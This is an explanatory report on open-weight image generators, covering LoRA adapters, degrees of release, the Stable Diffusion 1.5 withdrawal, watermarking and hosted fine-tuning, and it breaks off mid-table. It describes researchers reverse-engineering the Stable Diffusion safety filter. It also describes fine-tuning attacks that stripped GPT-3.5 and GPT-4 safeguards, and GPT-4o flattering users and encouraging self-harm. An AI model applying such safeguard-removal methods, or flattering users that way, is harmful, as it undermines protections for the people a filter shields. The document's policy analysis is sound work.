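# Releasing the weights of visual foundation models: developer control, intellectual property and misuse

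## What visual foundation models are and what is released with them

A visual foundation model is a large AI model trained on a broad collection of images or video and used for many different tasks. Some generate images or video from a written description. Others interpret existing images, for instance by outlining every car in a photograph. After training, the developer has the weights, which are a very long list of learned numbers, and a program that uses them to run the model. The developer can keep the weights on its own servers and sell access, let paying customers adapt the model there, or publish the weights for anyone to download. Most of the dispute is about publication, because anyone who has the weights can run and alter the model without asking the developer.

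### Generators and recognition models

A few companies make the best-known open generators. Stability AI, a British firm, released Stable Diffusion in 2022. The FLUX models come from Black Forest Labs, a German company whose team had worked on Stable Diffusion, according to movetheneedle.news' *Black Forest Labs widens access to AI image generation* (2026). Alibaba, the Chinese technology group, develops Qwen-Image for images and Wan for video. The newer models edit as well as generate. For example, Qwen-Image-2.1 can combine up to ten reference images in one composition, according to TechNode's *Alibaba’s Qwen open-sources Qwen-Image-2.1 for unified image generation and editing* (2026).

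Recognition models get less public attention, though many other systems depend on them. OpenAI trained CLIP (2021) on 400 million images with their captions. CLIP has two networks, one for images and one for text, and each turns its input into a list of numbers called an embedding. Training pulls the embedding of an image towards that of its own caption and pushes it away from those of other images' captions. A user can then sort photographs into categories the model wasn't trained on by finding the category name whose embedding is nearest to that of each photograph. Meta's DINO (2021) trains without captions. One copy of the network receives a crop of a picture and learns to match the output that a second, slowly changing copy gives for a different crop of the same picture. Meta's Segment Anything Model, or SAM (2023), takes an image and a hint such as a click or a box, and returns the outline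 of the object at that spot.

The two families share parts, and a recognition model that one company publishes can end up inside another company's generator. The first Stable Diffusion used CLIP's text network to process prompts. Willison (2025) noted in *Qwen-Image* that the first Qwen-Image builds on Alibaba's own Qwen2.5-VL, which processes both pictures and text. FLUX.2 similarly uses a model from the French company Mistral, according to AlternativeTo's *Black Forest Labs releases Flux 2 image models with open weights* (2025).

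### From noise to a picture

Most open generators are diffusion models or closely related models. FLUX.1, for example, uses flow matching, which the article *Out of the Black Forest* describes as "a form of diffusion". Flow matching uses simpler mathematics than standard diffusion.

Training starts with a picture and its caption. A component called an autoencoder compresses the picture into a smaller grid of numbers, the latent, written x₀. In the first Stable Diffusion a colour picture of 512 by 512 pixels, which is 786,432 numbers, shrank to a latent of 16,384. The training program then draws random noise ε of the same shape, picks a random time t between 0 and 1, and mixes the two:

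x_t = (1 − t)·x₀ + t·ε

At t = 0 the mixture is the clean picture, and at t = 1 it is pure noise. The image model receives the mixture, the time t and the caption c, and produces an estimate v of the direction from the picture x₀ to the noise ε, which is ε − x₀. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the squared error ‖v(x_t, t, c) − (ε − x₀)‖² over a very large number of pictures. Older diffusion models use a different mixing formula and usually estimate the noise itself.

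Generation runs the process backwards:

1. The text encoder turns the user's prompt into embeddings.
2. The program draws a latent of pure noise.
3. The image model estimates the direction towards noise, and the program takes a small step the opposite way. It repeats this until t reaches 0.
4. The decoder, which is the second half of the autoencoder, expands the finished latent into pixels.
5. If the operator has installed a filter, it checks the prompt or the picture and can block the result.

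Many generators make the estimate in step 3 twice, once with the prompt and once without, and exaggerate the difference so that the picture follows the prompt more closely. This doubles the work at each step. More steps also make generation slower, so developers often train a second, "distilled" version of a model that needs fewer. In the timing tests that accompany Black Forest Labs' *FLUX 3 Image Klein* (2026), the ordinary version took 50 steps and the distilled version took 16.

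These components are separate files. *Qwen-Image*, the company Runware's copy of the model on Hugging Face (the largest site for sharing models), has separate folders for the text encoder, the tokenizer (which splits the prompt into pieces), the image model, the autoencoder and the scheduler (which sets the step sizes). It doesn't include a filter, whereas Stable Diffusion shipped with one. People also share components individually. Unsloth AI's *Qwen-Image-2.1-GGUF* is a compressed copy of the image model alone, so users have to add the autoencoder and text encoder.

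This makes a model's advertised size a little misleading. Black Forest Labs lists FLUX 3 Image Klein at 5.6 billion parameters (another word for weights) but, like other publishers, doesn't count the text encoder. The first Qwen-Image has 20 billion parameters, which would take up about 40 gigabytes at two bytes each. Willison put its full repository at 53.97 gigabytes, and the text encoder accounts for most of the difference.

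### What a release can contain

Developers choose which of the following to publish, and few publish all of them.

- Inference code, the program that loads the weights and produces pictures.
- Weights, often in several versions. FLUX 3 Image Klein came as a version for fine-tuning, a distilled version, and builds that store each number less precisely to fit smaller graphics cards. The generator takes 11.2 gigabytes at two bytes per number and 5.6 at one.
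- Training code, the program that produced the weights from the data. An outsider can fine-tune a model without it, because independent programmers write their own tools for the popular models.
- Training data, or at least a list of where it came from. Stable Diffusion was unusual here, since its pictures came from LAION-5B, a public index of images on the web.
- A filter. With its open-weight models Black Forest Labs supplies filters for others to install, as the company explains in Black Forest Labs' *Capable, Open, and Safe* (2026).
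- A licence, which sets the terms of use. One licence can cover the whole bundle: the definition of the model in Black Forest Labs' *FLUX Non-Commercial License v2.1* takes in algorithms, checkpoints (saved sets of weights), parameters and source code.

Developers who release a visual foundation model usually publish its weights, inference code and a licence. A typical example is Tencent's repository for *HunyuanImage-2.1* (2025), which contains model definitions, trained weights and the code to run them.

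Such a release is open-weight, meaning that anyone can download and run the weights, regardless of what the licence permits. "Open source" is a stricter term, although journalists and companies often use it for open-weight releases. The Open Source Initiative, which has long approved software licences, adopted a definition of open-source AI in 2024. It requires a system to come with its weights, the code for training and running it, and detailed information about the training data. Everyone must also be free to use, study, change and share the system for any purpose.

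FLUX.2 [dev], the largest open-weight model in the FLUX.2 family, falls well short of that standard. Its weights are on Hugging Face behind a form, and its licence excludes commercial use. The European Open Source AI Index's *FLUX* entry records no training code, list of data sources or scientific paper. Qwen-Image-2.1 also falls short, though TechNode called it open-source. Its licence covers research, and businesses need a separate one, according to gen-ai.news (2026). A single release can also mix terms. According to VentureBeat's *Black Forest Labs launches Flux.2 AI image models to challenge Nano Banana*, Black Forest Labs put the FLUX.2 autoencoder under Apache 2.0, a permissive software licence, but restricted the [dev] image model and kept [pro] and [flex] on its own servers.

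### Fine-tuning and adapters

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples. A museum might use it to teach a generator the look of its own collection. The direct method adjusts every weight and produces a new file as large as the original. A common set-up needs about 16 bytes of memory per weight during training, or about 90 gigabytes for a model with 5.6 billion weights, more than any consumer graphics card has.

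Most hobbyists use an adapter instead. The standard kind is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which Edward Hu and colleagues at Microsoft devised in 2021 for language models. A neural network consists largely of matrices, tables of weights that transform one list of numbers into another. LoRA leaves each original matrix W as it is and learns a correction, so that the adapted layer uses

W + BA

If W has d_out rows and d_in columns, B has d_out rows and r columns, while A has r rows and d_in columns. Their product BA therefore has the same shape as W. The rank r is small and sets the size of the adapter.

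FLUX.1 has an internal width of 3,072, and a 3,072 × 3,072 matrix holds 9,437,184 numbers. A rank-16 adapter for that matrix needs 3,072 × 16 = 49,152 numbers for each of B and A, or 98,304 in total, which is about 1% of the original. The share is about 0.25% at rank 4 and a little over 8% at rank 128. An adapter for a whole model repeats this for many matrices and is usually megabytes in size, while the model is gigabytes.

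Africa, Heine and colleagues (2026) give a simplified account of how so small a correction can teach a model a new face or style. Their paper, *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights*, aims to recognise adapters that people made to produce child sexual abuse material (CSAM). In the simplest case the correction is ΔW = γ·w·aᵀ, where a stands for a cue in the input, w for a direction in the output and γ for strength. Applied to an input x, it gives γ(aᵀx)·w. When the cue is present, aᵀx is large and the layer adds the new subject to its usual output; otherwise it adds almost nothing. A rank-16 adapter amounts to sixteen such pairs of cue and direction in every matrix it changes. This account is idealised, but it explains why an adapted model can behave much like the original until a prompt includes the right word.

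Kamachee, Casper and colleagues (2025) report in *Video Deepfake Abuse* that DreamBooth, a personalisation method from September 2022 that people often combine with LoRA, works from as few as three to five pictures of a subject. Running an adapter adds around 5% to generation time for FLUX 3 Image Klein, according to Black Forest Labs' announcement as reproduced in Releasebot's *Black Forest Labs Release Notes* (2026). A user who adds BA to W once and saves the sum avoids the extra time. An adapter is a correction to one particular model, so its users need that model's weights or a service that runs them.

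Africa and colleagues collected data on 63,288 image adapters from a large hosting platform, which gives some idea of what people build. Of the adapters whose rank they could read, 47.4% had a rank of 16, by far the most common value. Of those with a known base model, 68.7% used a version of FLUX and 18.5% used SDXL, a Stable Diffusion model from 2023. These are percentages of uploaded files, and people may use popular adapters far more than their share of uploads suggests.

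### From DALL-E 2 to the models of late 2026

- April 2022: OpenAI released DALL-E 2, which made nearly photorealistic pictures from a short text. It kept the weights and gave access only through its own service.
- August 2022: Stability AI published the weights of Stable Diffusion. Kamachee and colleagues treat these two releases as the point at which realistic image generation became quick and easy, and Stable Diffusion as the one that put it within general reach.
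- August 2024: Black Forest Labs launched with FLUX.1, in versions under several different licences.
- August 2025: Alibaba published Qwen-Image, its first image generator under that name, under Apache 2.0. By October its Wan 2.x was among ten open-weight families of video generators that Kamachee and colleagues found with more than 10,000 downloads a month on Hugging Face.
- November 2025: Black Forest Labs published FLUX.2 [dev], with 32 billion parameters. The smaller [klein] models followed in January 2026, by the dates in Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.2* (2025) repository.
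- February 2026: Alibaba launched Qwen-Image-2.0 as a hosted service only, as reported in The Decoder's *Qwen-Image-2.0 renders ancient Chinese calligraphy and PowerPoint slides*.
- July 2026: Black Forest Labs' *FLUX 3* (2026) introduced a model that learns from images, video and audio together, at first in early access.
- August 2026: Alibaba launched Wan3.0, which makes clips of up to 30 seconds. The launch notice in 每日经济新闻's *阿里视频生成大模型Wan3.0正式上线* (2026), a report in a Chinese business daily, does not mention downloadable weights.
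- September 2026: Black Forest Labs published FLUX 3 Action, an open-weight model that predicts video and a robot's movements together. Alibaba published the weights of Qwen-Image-2.1.
- October 2026: Black Forest Labs published the weights of FLUX 3 Image Klein.
- December 2026: the company launched FLUX 3.1 Image on its own studio and paid interface. Businesses can license FLUX weights privately and run them on their own machines, according to Black Forest Labs' *Introducing FLUX 3.1 Image* (2026).

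As of early December 2026, the current open-weight image models from Black Forest Labs and Alibaba are FLUX 3 Image Klein and Qwen-Image-2.1. Alibaba's models shrank from 20 billion parameters to 7 billion in thirteen months, and Black Forest Labs' from 32 billion to 5.6 billion in eleven. Quality has not fallen with size. In Black Forest Labs' own text-to-image evaluations, FLUX 3 Image Klein scored 91 Elo points higher than the 9-billion-parameter [klein] model it succeeds, which on the usual scale means raters would prefer it about 63 times in 100. It runs on a graphics card with 8 gigabytes of memory and makes a picture in about four seconds on a good consumer card.

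The terms have become more restrictive over the same period. Alibaba moved from Apache 2.0 to a research licence. Black Forest Labs released its smallest FLUX.2 models under Apache 2.0, but it now allows free commercial use of FLUX 3 Image Klein only by individuals and by companies with annual revenue under $5 million. Neither company could apply the new terms to its older models, and the adapter counts suggest that many people still build on them.

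### From developer to user

An open model often passes through several other parties between its developer and the person who makes a picture with it. Kamachee and colleagues describe this chain for video models. A developer publishes a model on a hosting platform, such as Hugging Face or Civitai. Modifiers download it, make specialised versions and upload those to the platform, and this cycle can repeat many times. Other people build applications on the results for users with no technical skill. Users with a little more skill can download a model from the platform and run it at home. Kamachee and colleagues regard developers and platforms as the bottlenecks, because few companies train base models and few sites distribute them, while very many people use them.

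Alibaba's team put Qwen-Image-2.1 on Hugging Face and ModelScope, a Chinese equivalent, in September 2026. Unsloth AI soon compressed the model and uploaded its own version, still under the research licence, for use in desktop programs that anyone can install. A person who makes a picture this way may never deal with Alibaba.

The deployer, who runs the model and offers it to users, may also have had no part in developing it. NVIDIA offers one of the FLUX.2 [klein] models on its own trial service. The documentation, NVIDIA's *flux.2-klein-4b*, states that NVIDIA neither owns nor developed the model, and the terms list a guardrail from NVIDIA's Cosmos range. Adobe, Canva, Meta and Microsoft also build on FLUX, according to Black Forest Labs. One company can hold several of these positions. Black Forest Labs is both developer and deployer when a customer uses its paid interface, but only the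 developer when the customer downloads the weights.

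## What a developer can see, block and withdraw at each degree of openness

When a customer makes a picture through Black Forest Labs' paid interface, the company runs the model, so it can see the request and turn it down. When the same customer downloads the weights, it can do neither. Control over a model consists of four separate powers:

- observing use, which means seeing what people ask for and what they get;
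- refusing a request, or every request from a particular user;
- repairing a fault for all users at once;
- withdrawing the model, so that nobody can go on using it.

Whoever runs the model has these powers. On NVIDIA's trial service for FLUX.2 [klein], NVIDIA can log and refuse requests, but the model's developer, Black Forest Labs, can't. When someone runs the model at home, only that person has the four powers over that copy.

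### The release gradient

Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, replaced the choice between "open" and "closed" with six levels: fully closed, staged release, hosted access, access through an API, downloadable and fully open. An API (application programming interface) lets a customer's software send requests to the developer's servers. Solaiman treated fine-tuning as an extra function of an API, and gating, where someone approves each user, as a separate choice that a developer can combine with several levels.

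The table gives both their own rows because they change what the developer controls. It leaves out fully closed models, which have no outside users, and staged release, which moves a model from one row to the next.

| Degree of release | Observe use | Refuse a request | Repair for all users | Withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted app | Prompts, pictures and accounts | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| API | Requests, but often not the end user | Yes | Yes | Yes |
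| Fine-tuning service | Requests and training images | Yes, but harder to judge | Yes, but customers' adapters may stop working | Yes |
| Weights on application | Names of applicants | Only the download | No, but the developer can notify applicants | Only new downloads |
| Open weights | Download counts and public derivatives | No | No | Only the developer's own page |
| Weights with data and code | As for open weights | No | No | As for open weights, and others can rebuild the model |

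A developer knows less about who is using its model through an API than through its own app, because an API request may come from another company's software on behalf of someone unknown to the developer. The developer can still log the request, limit how many pictures the customer makes and cut the customer off. A fine-tuning service, where customers train the model on the developer's machines, makes it harder to decide what to refuse, because the developer has to judge training images as well as prompts. It also makes the model harder to fix, since customers' existing adapters may not work with a corrected version.

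A developer loses the most control when someone first downloads the weights, even if applicants have to fill in a form. It can no longer see or block what happens on the recipient's machine. Solaiman considered gating unreliable for downloadable models, because researchers share files within their own circles and the developer can't tell whether someone has passed the weights on, but she still thought it a useful barrier. A form at least lets the developer choose the first recipients, which it can't do if the weights are open to everyone.

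Publishing the training data and code doesn't reduce the developer's control over the released model, because the developer has none left. It lets outsiders rebuild the model with changes and find faults that the developer missed. O'Brien and Hadero (2023), in *Top AI image generators are getting trained on thousands of illegal pictures*, reported that the Stanford Internet Observatory had found more than 3,200 images of suspected child sexual abuse in LAION, the public index used to train Stable Diffusion. LAION took its datasets down. Eight months later it issued a version from which researchers had deleted more than 2,000 links, according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*. The deletions fixed the index for future users but did not change models already trained on the old version.

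### The Stable Diffusion safety checker

Stable Diffusion 1 came with a filter called the safety checker. Rando, Paleka and colleagues (2022), in *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*, worked out from the public code how the version for Stable Diffusion 1.4 operates. It starts once the image model has finished a picture:

1. CLIP's image network turns the picture into an embedding v.
2. The program compares v with 17 stored embeddings, c₁ to c₁₇, each of which stands for a sensitive concept. The developers made them by putting words through CLIP's text network. Because CLIP matches pictures with descriptions, a picture of one of these concepts should have an embedding near the stored one.
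3. The measure of nearness is cosine similarity, v·cᵢ / (‖v‖‖cᵢ‖). It equals 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.
4. Each concept has its own threshold τᵢ. If the similarity exceeds the threshold for any of the 17, the program blacks out the picture.

Three more stored embeddings represent depictions of children. When a picture is close to one of these, the program lowers all 17 thresholds. For example, a picture that scores 0.195 against a concept with a threshold of 0.20 would normally pass, but the program blocks it if it has lowered the threshold to 0.19.

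The developers published the embeddings without the words behind them. Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion v1-5 Model Card* says this was to make the filter harder to reverse-engineer, but the team told Rando and colleagues that it was to limit users' exposure to explicit content. The researchers recovered 15 of the 17 words exactly and found near-perfect matches for the other two. All 17 concern nudity or sex, so the filter doesn't check for violence. Rando and colleagues argued that developers should document their filters openly, as good practice in computer security requires, so that people who build on a model know what the filter misses.

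Better documentation would help those people, but users could still turn the checker off. The checker is a separate file and plays no part in making the picture. Another program runs the image model and then the checker, and on a home computer the user controls that program. A much more accurate checker would be just as easy to bypass. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, likewise consider external filters very valuable to release alongside open weights, but trivial for users to disable.

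The checker is therefore useful mainly to deployers who want it. A company that builds a drawing app for schools, for example, can install it and add stricter filters. The model card advises against using the model in products without additional safety mechanisms, because the model's training data includes adult material.

### The same filter on a server

If the developer runs the same checker on its own server, the user can't remove it, because the server makes the picture and sends it only if it passes. A user can still look for requests that produce pictures the checker wrongly accepts, but repeated attempts appear in the logs, and the developer can suspend the account or change the checker's thresholds for everyone.

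Kamachee and colleagues list several measures OpenAI used for DALL-E 2: filters on prompts and finished pictures, a block on celebrity names, registration with a verified email address, suspensions for suspicious activity and continuous updates on the server. Researchers later got DALL-E 2 to produce some explicit pictures, but Kamachee and colleagues knew of no evidence that anyone had used it successfully and at scale to make intimate images of particular people.

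This is probably due partly to the safeguards, but also to timing. Four months after DALL-E 2 appeared, people who wanted such images could download Stable Diffusion and avoid OpenAI's checks, so DALL-E 2's record can't show how well its safeguards would have worked if it had been the only good generator.

Central refusal also blocks some legitimate uses. Solaiman notes that a filter may not be able to tell sexual content from other nudity, and that blocking sensitive topics can exclude whole identity groups. In a small trial by Rando and colleagues, the Stable Diffusion checker blocked 8 of 15 harmless pictures of Donald Trump jumping into a pool in a swimsuit, but none when they replaced him with Joe Biden or "a woman". Users of a hosted service would have to wait for the company to correct such an error, while people who run the model themselves can correct it or ignore the result.

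### Repair, recall and Stable Diffusion 1.5

The operator of a hosted service could fix the same error for everyone in one update. The developer of an open model could publish a better checker, but each user would have to install it.

Casper and colleagues give a more serious example from language models. After OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025, outside testers found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored an earlier version. OpenAI couldn't do the same with its open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, which had more than 3 million downloads a month when Casper and colleagues wrote. It could stop offering the model, but it couldn't change or recall the copies people had already downloaded.

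Stable Diffusion 1.5 shows what happens when a publisher withdraws an open model. *Mitigating the risk of generative AI models creating Child Sexual Abuse Materials* (2024), a case study by the American child-safety nonprofit Thorn, traces the model's history from October 2022, when the New York company Runway released it. Runway had developed it with a research group at the University of Munich, using computing power supplied by Stability AI.

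Stability AI soon disputed Runway's right to publish. In *Legal issue(s)*, a discussion on Runway's Hugging Face page, the platform marked the repository as subject to disputed rights and waited for a formal legal request. Stability AI then dropped the matter. Although it had paid for much of the work, it couldn't remove the file on its own, because only Runway and Hugging Face could delete the page.

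In June 2023 Thorn and Stanford researchers reported that offenders were using Stable Diffusion to make child sexual abuse material. David Thiel, who wrote Stanford's December report on the model's training data, called on legitimate platforms to stop offering older versions. Lloyd Richardson of the Canadian Centre for Child Protection doubted that anyone could undo the release. He told O'Brien and Hadero that "we can't take that back" because many people already had the model on their own machines.

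Runway removed its repository on 29 August 2024 and described this as a "planned deprecation" of research models that it no longer maintained. Two AI safety experts had been pressing the companies about the model, and their IEEE Spectrum article *Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for Making Child Porn?* (2024) suggested that their questions had prompted the removal. Hugging Face told them that it hadn't taken the model down. The model had more than 6 million downloads on Hugging Face in the previous month, more than any other image generator. Civitai still offered it, along with hundreds of derivative models.

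By 7 September, nine days after the removal, a volunteer group had a copy on Hugging Face. The group's page, Hugging Face's *SD v1.5*, at one point showed 3.77 million downloads for the main model, and Hugging Face later showed 2.36 million. These figures cover roughly the past month and include repeated requests from automated programs, so they overstate the number of people downloading the model. They still show that a single copy was soon serving demand of the same order as the original. Another user posted what Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion v1.5* page describes as an archival re-upload.

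The removal mostly inconvenienced people whose software automatically downloaded files from Runway's page. Nair explained the problem in a post for users of Diffusers, a widely used library for running these models. Anyone with a saved copy could keep using it, and everyone else could set their software to download from another repository.

In November 2024, three months after the removal, Thorn still described derivatives of Stable Diffusion 1.5 as the most popular means of making abuse images in the dark-web communities it studied. Some of its evidence must predate the removal, and users had had little time to change their habits. Downloads on Hugging Face fell, but an ageing model loses users anyway. The removal clearly didn't stop people from using the model. It may have put off some casual users, though nobody appears to have measured this.

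A wider recall would need every platform that holds a copy to cooperate. Rebecca Portnoff of Thorn suggested in 2023 that platforms identify misused models by their hashes, which are short digital signatures, as they already do with known abuse images. But an ordinary file hash finds only identical copies, and fine-tuning produces a different file. Users can also move files faster than platforms coordinate. 404 Media reported in *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* that when Civitai banned models of real people, users re-uploaded more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face.

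### What a developer can still learn after release

*Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* (Mai, Heine and colleagues, 2026) describes the limited information a developer can still get after releasing a model's weights. Many open-weight developers ask people for contact details and agreement to a use policy before letting them download the model. This gives the developer a list of recipients and a way to reach them if it finds a serious fault, but it doesn't show what they do with the model or whether they share it.

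Hosting platforms also publish download counts, the base model each uploader has declared, and example pictures. Uploaders supply much of this information and can falsify it, and it is lost when people exchange models in private groups. Casper and colleagues note that methods exist for reconstructing a model's ancestry from its weights alone, so researchers who have a copy of the file can sometimes check the declared ancestry.

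A watermark, a usually invisible pattern that a detector can read, can help trace a picture after it leaves the machine that made it. Separate software can add one to each finished picture, but a user who runs the model can leave that software out, as with the safety checker. Developers have therefore tried to build watermarking into the weights.

*The Stable Signature* (2023), by Pierre Fernandez and colleagues, puts the watermark in the decoder. The watermark is a fixed message m of k bits (zeros and ones). The encoder compresses a training picture into a latent z, and a copy of the decoder, D_m, turns z back into a picture. A separate network, the extractor, reads a message m′ from that picture. Training adjusts D_m until m′ matches m, while keeping the picture close to the original decoder's output for the same z. This takes 100 rounds of four images each, about a minute on one graphics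 card, and doesn't change the image model itself.

A message of k bits allows 2ᵏ different signatures, so a developer could give each business customer its own. With a public download, everyone gets the same decoder, so the mark identifies the model but not the user. The mark can still help an investigation. Mai and colleagues give the example of a marked picture on a seized device. The mark shows which model made the picture and, with other evidence, may help the police establish that the owner created it rather than downloaded it. The developer can look for marked pictures that circulate online but can't see those that people keep to themselves.

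Whether such marks survive further training is less certain, and Mai and colleagues call the research mixed. *Stable Signature is Unstable* (2024), by Yuepeng Hu and colleagues, reports that Fernandez's mark could be removed from a model. *Cert-LAS* (2026), by Leyi Qi and colleagues, examines how a developer can prove that a suspect model derives from its own. Qi and colleagues put a watermark in Stable Diffusion 1.4 and then adapted the model with three common methods, including LoRA and DreamBooth. The adapted models learned their new subjects and made good pictures. A developer can therefore mark a model without spoiling it for people who want to customise it, though the quality of the pictures doesn't show whether the mark has survived.

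A marking method may hold up well when a hobbyist fine-tunes a model to teach it a new style, because the hobbyist has no reason to attack the mark. The same method may fail against someone who makes illegal images and does have a reason to attack it. Finding a mark is therefore useful evidence of where a picture came from, but its absence shows very little, since the picture may come from another model or from a copy whose owner removed the mark.

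### Releasing in stages

Since a developer can't recall the weights once it publishes them, it has a strong reason to look for problems first. In a staged release, it first gives access only to a few people or only through its own servers, studies what happens, and widens access later. OpenAI staged the release of its language model GPT-2 in 2019, publishing four sizes from smallest to largest over nine months while it studied possible harms with outside partners.

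Stability AI also began Stable Diffusion's release in stages, but the first stage lasted less than two weeks. According to Rando and colleagues, the company announced a controlled release for researchers on 10 August 2022, and the public release followed on 22 August. Solaiman says the weights leaked after 12 days. The developers added the safety checker only three days before the public release, which left almost no time to test it on users. Solaiman estimates that substantial research on a system's social effects takes at least many weeks and sometimes years.

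Some developers of language models now have policies for releasing them in stages. In *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026), the American company Thinking Machines accepts that release is irreversible and proposes intermediate steps, such as a monitored API and hosted fine-tuning, with wider access only when the evidence supports it. Before releasing its open-weight model Inkling, the company ran its own safety tests, gave four outside organisations early access, and fine-tuned the model to find out how dangerous others could make it.

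OpenAI had run similar fine-tuning tests on gpt-oss and delayed its release in July 2025 for further safety work. But Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel point out in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar capability within weeks and presented no comparable evaluations. No shared standard required such evaluations. A cautious developer can delay its own model, but people who want its capabilities may soon get them from a competitor.

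During a hosted stage, a developer can see which pictures people ask for and which requests get past the filters, but learns less about what people will do once they can change the weights. Casper and colleagues suggest that the developer could open a fine-tuning API during this stage without restricting the training data, to see realistic misuse. They expect malicious users to have little reason to disguise their data if the service doesn't block it. But someone planning a crime has good reason to avoid a service that keeps records, especially if the weights are due out in a few months. For child sexual abuse material, the approach is unacceptable because the provider would knowingly be helping to produce it.

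Other intermediate forms would let people use a model on their own machines without giving them all of it. Casper and colleagues discuss three:

- Split deployment runs part of the model on the user's machine and part on the developer's server. An image model has to exchange data with the server at every step, so a picture that takes 50 steps needs at least 50 exchanges.
- Hardware locking ties a model to approved, secure chips, which may be too expensive for small developers.
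- Homomorphic encryption allows computation on encrypted data. The developer would publish an encrypted model and keep the ability to prepare inputs for it. Existing systems can handle models with tens of millions of parameters, and FLUX 3 Image Klein has 5.6 billion.

Even an ordinary hosted stage is expensive for a small developer. At four seconds a picture, a consumer graphics card running FLUX 3 Image Klein can make at most 21,600 pictures a day. A public trial that produced a million a day would need 47 cards running continuously, as well as people to read the logs and handle complaints. A large company can charge for access during this stage, but a university group that intended to give its model away would have to find the money. If it published the weights immediately, users would pay the running costs instead. Requiring every developer to host its model first would favour companies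 that already have servers, and one of Solaiman's main arguments for openness is that it keeps such companies from concentrating power.

The group could instead send the weights to a few vetted testers, which costs little. But each tester would then have a complete copy, and a single leak would amount to a public release.

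## Fine-tuning services that keep the weights with the provider

A company can get an image generator to draw its mascot without having a copy of the model. It sends pictures of the mascot to a fine-tuning service, which trains an adapter on the provider's machines and runs it there to produce the images the company requests. Because the provider keeps both the base model and the adapter, it can monitor how they are used, refuse requests, and fix or withdraw them.

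### From upload to finished picture

Adobe offers a service of this kind called Firefly custom models. Adobe (2025) describes the training process in a security fact sheet for business customers. The customer's administrator decides which employees may train models. An authorized employee signs in, chooses whether to train the model on a style or a subject, and uploads at least ten images. Adobe scans the files for viruses, encrypts them with a customer-managed key, and stores them in the customer's section of its cloud storage.

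Adobe now has the images and knows which account sent them. It could check them for nudity, known abuse material or famous faces, and cancel the job before training starts, though the fact sheet describes only the virus scan. Individual subscribers also get a score for their set of images, and Adobe recommends 85 or higher. According to Adobe's *Train Firefly Custom Models (beta)*, the score measures how well the images suit training, so a high score doesn't mean the customer has the right to use them.

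Training takes between half an hour and several hours and produces what Adobe calls "delta weights", which serve as an adapter. Adobe stores them with the customer's files. When one of the customer's employees requests an image, the server checks that the employee may use the custom model, combines the delta weights with the Firefly base model and generates the image.

If the employee downloads the picture, Adobe attaches Content Credentials, a signed record that lists the tools that made it but omits the prompt. Adobe keeps a copy of the record in case someone strips it from the file, and permanently stores data on which custom model the employee used. These records should help an investigator trace a picture to a custom model and its owner, which is rarely possible when people run open weights at home.

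The provider can also filter each request. Black Forest Labs checks what customers submit to its paid interface and then the finished picture, using filters that an adapter can't disable. When the company blocks something, it returns the reason, such as violence or sexual content, according to its *Release notes*.

### Did the person in the photographs agree?

None of these checks can establish that the person pictured has consented. Kamachee and colleagues point out that personalisation needs so few pictures that those on a social media page or in a school yearbook are enough to target almost anyone. Fifteen portraits of a woman look the same to the provider whether she is the customer, an actor who has signed a release, or the customer's former partner, who doesn't know the pictures are being used.

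Adobe lets customers train a model on a person (*Create and train custom models*). Before training begins, the customer must confirm that they have the necessary rights and that their use of the model won't infringe anyone's likeness or privacy. The person in the photographs takes no part in this confirmation. Weatherbed (2026) reported in *Adobe’s AI image generator can now be trained on your own art* that an Adobe spokesperson pointed to only one active check to back it up, in which Firefly looks for files whose creators have opted out of AI use.

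The opt-out works only if the creator has embedded it in the file, as described in Adobe's *Content Credentials generative AI training and usage preference*. It protects photographers and illustrators who know about it, but does much less for the people in the photographs, since someone else usually took the picture and controls the original file.

OpenAI has a stricter rule for fine-tuning GPT-4o to interpret images. According to its *Vision fine-tuning*, OpenAI scans the training images and excludes any that contain people, faces or children. Microsoft, which also offers GPT-4o fine-tuning, skips images with people or faces too. The rule largely avoids the consent problem, but it prevents legitimate work such as training a model to notice whether builders are wearing helmets.

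The scan may also reject harmless images. In *Issue with Too Many Image Skipping During Vision-Fine-Tuning*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a customer complained that the service had skipped 1,730 of 9,443 examples, although nearly all the pictures showed plants. Some were skipped because of broken links or invalid formats, so the post doesn't give a reliable error rate for the scan.

OpenAI could exclude people without losing much because its service doesn't train a model to generate pictures. A generator service with the same rule would lose much of its fashion and advertising business. It could instead ask each person to confirm their consent directly. In 2025, OpenAI's Sora video app had people record a short video of themselves before others could put them in clips, and let them revoke permission later. Direct consent would suit a training set of one actor, but not crowd scenes or people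 who have died.

An actor may also agree to one advertising campaign and object to the next. A hosted service can disable the adapter if the actor objects, but the actor first has to learn that the adapter exists and who runs it.

### Testing the finished model

OpenAI tests each fine-tuned model in 13 categories, including harassment, self-harm and sexual content involving minors. If too many examples in a category fail, it blocks the model from deployment and tells the customer which category was responsible. OpenAI also said in *Introducing vision to the fine-tuning API* (2024) that it would keep running automated tests and monitoring use.

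Research on language models shows why such tests are necessary. In 2023 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's own service on ten harmful examples, for less than 20 cents. The model then complied with nearly any harmful instruction. Training on ordinary, harmless data also weakened its safeguards, though less. In 2024 Danny Halawi and colleagues got a harmful version of GPT-4 past data screening and safety tests, so a provider can't rely on those checks against a determined customer.

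There is less evidence on image models. Sanghyun Kim and colleagues found in 2024 that diffusion models trained to suppress nudity could produce it again after fine-tuning, even on harmless pictures. This is a good reason for providers of image services to also keep filters outside the model.

Neither content filters nor tests of the adapted model solve the consent problem. A nudity or violence filter would not flag a picture of a private person at a political rally she never attended, and a test of the model would show only that it can produce a good likeness of her, not whether she consented.

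### Which services remain

Of four commercial services that let customers fine-tune a closed image generator, three have shut since October 2025.

| Service | What customers adapt | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Black Forest Labs, FLUX.1 fine-tuning | Image generator | Closed 31 October 2025 |
| Google, Imagen subject and style tuning | Image generator | Closed 31 December 2025 |
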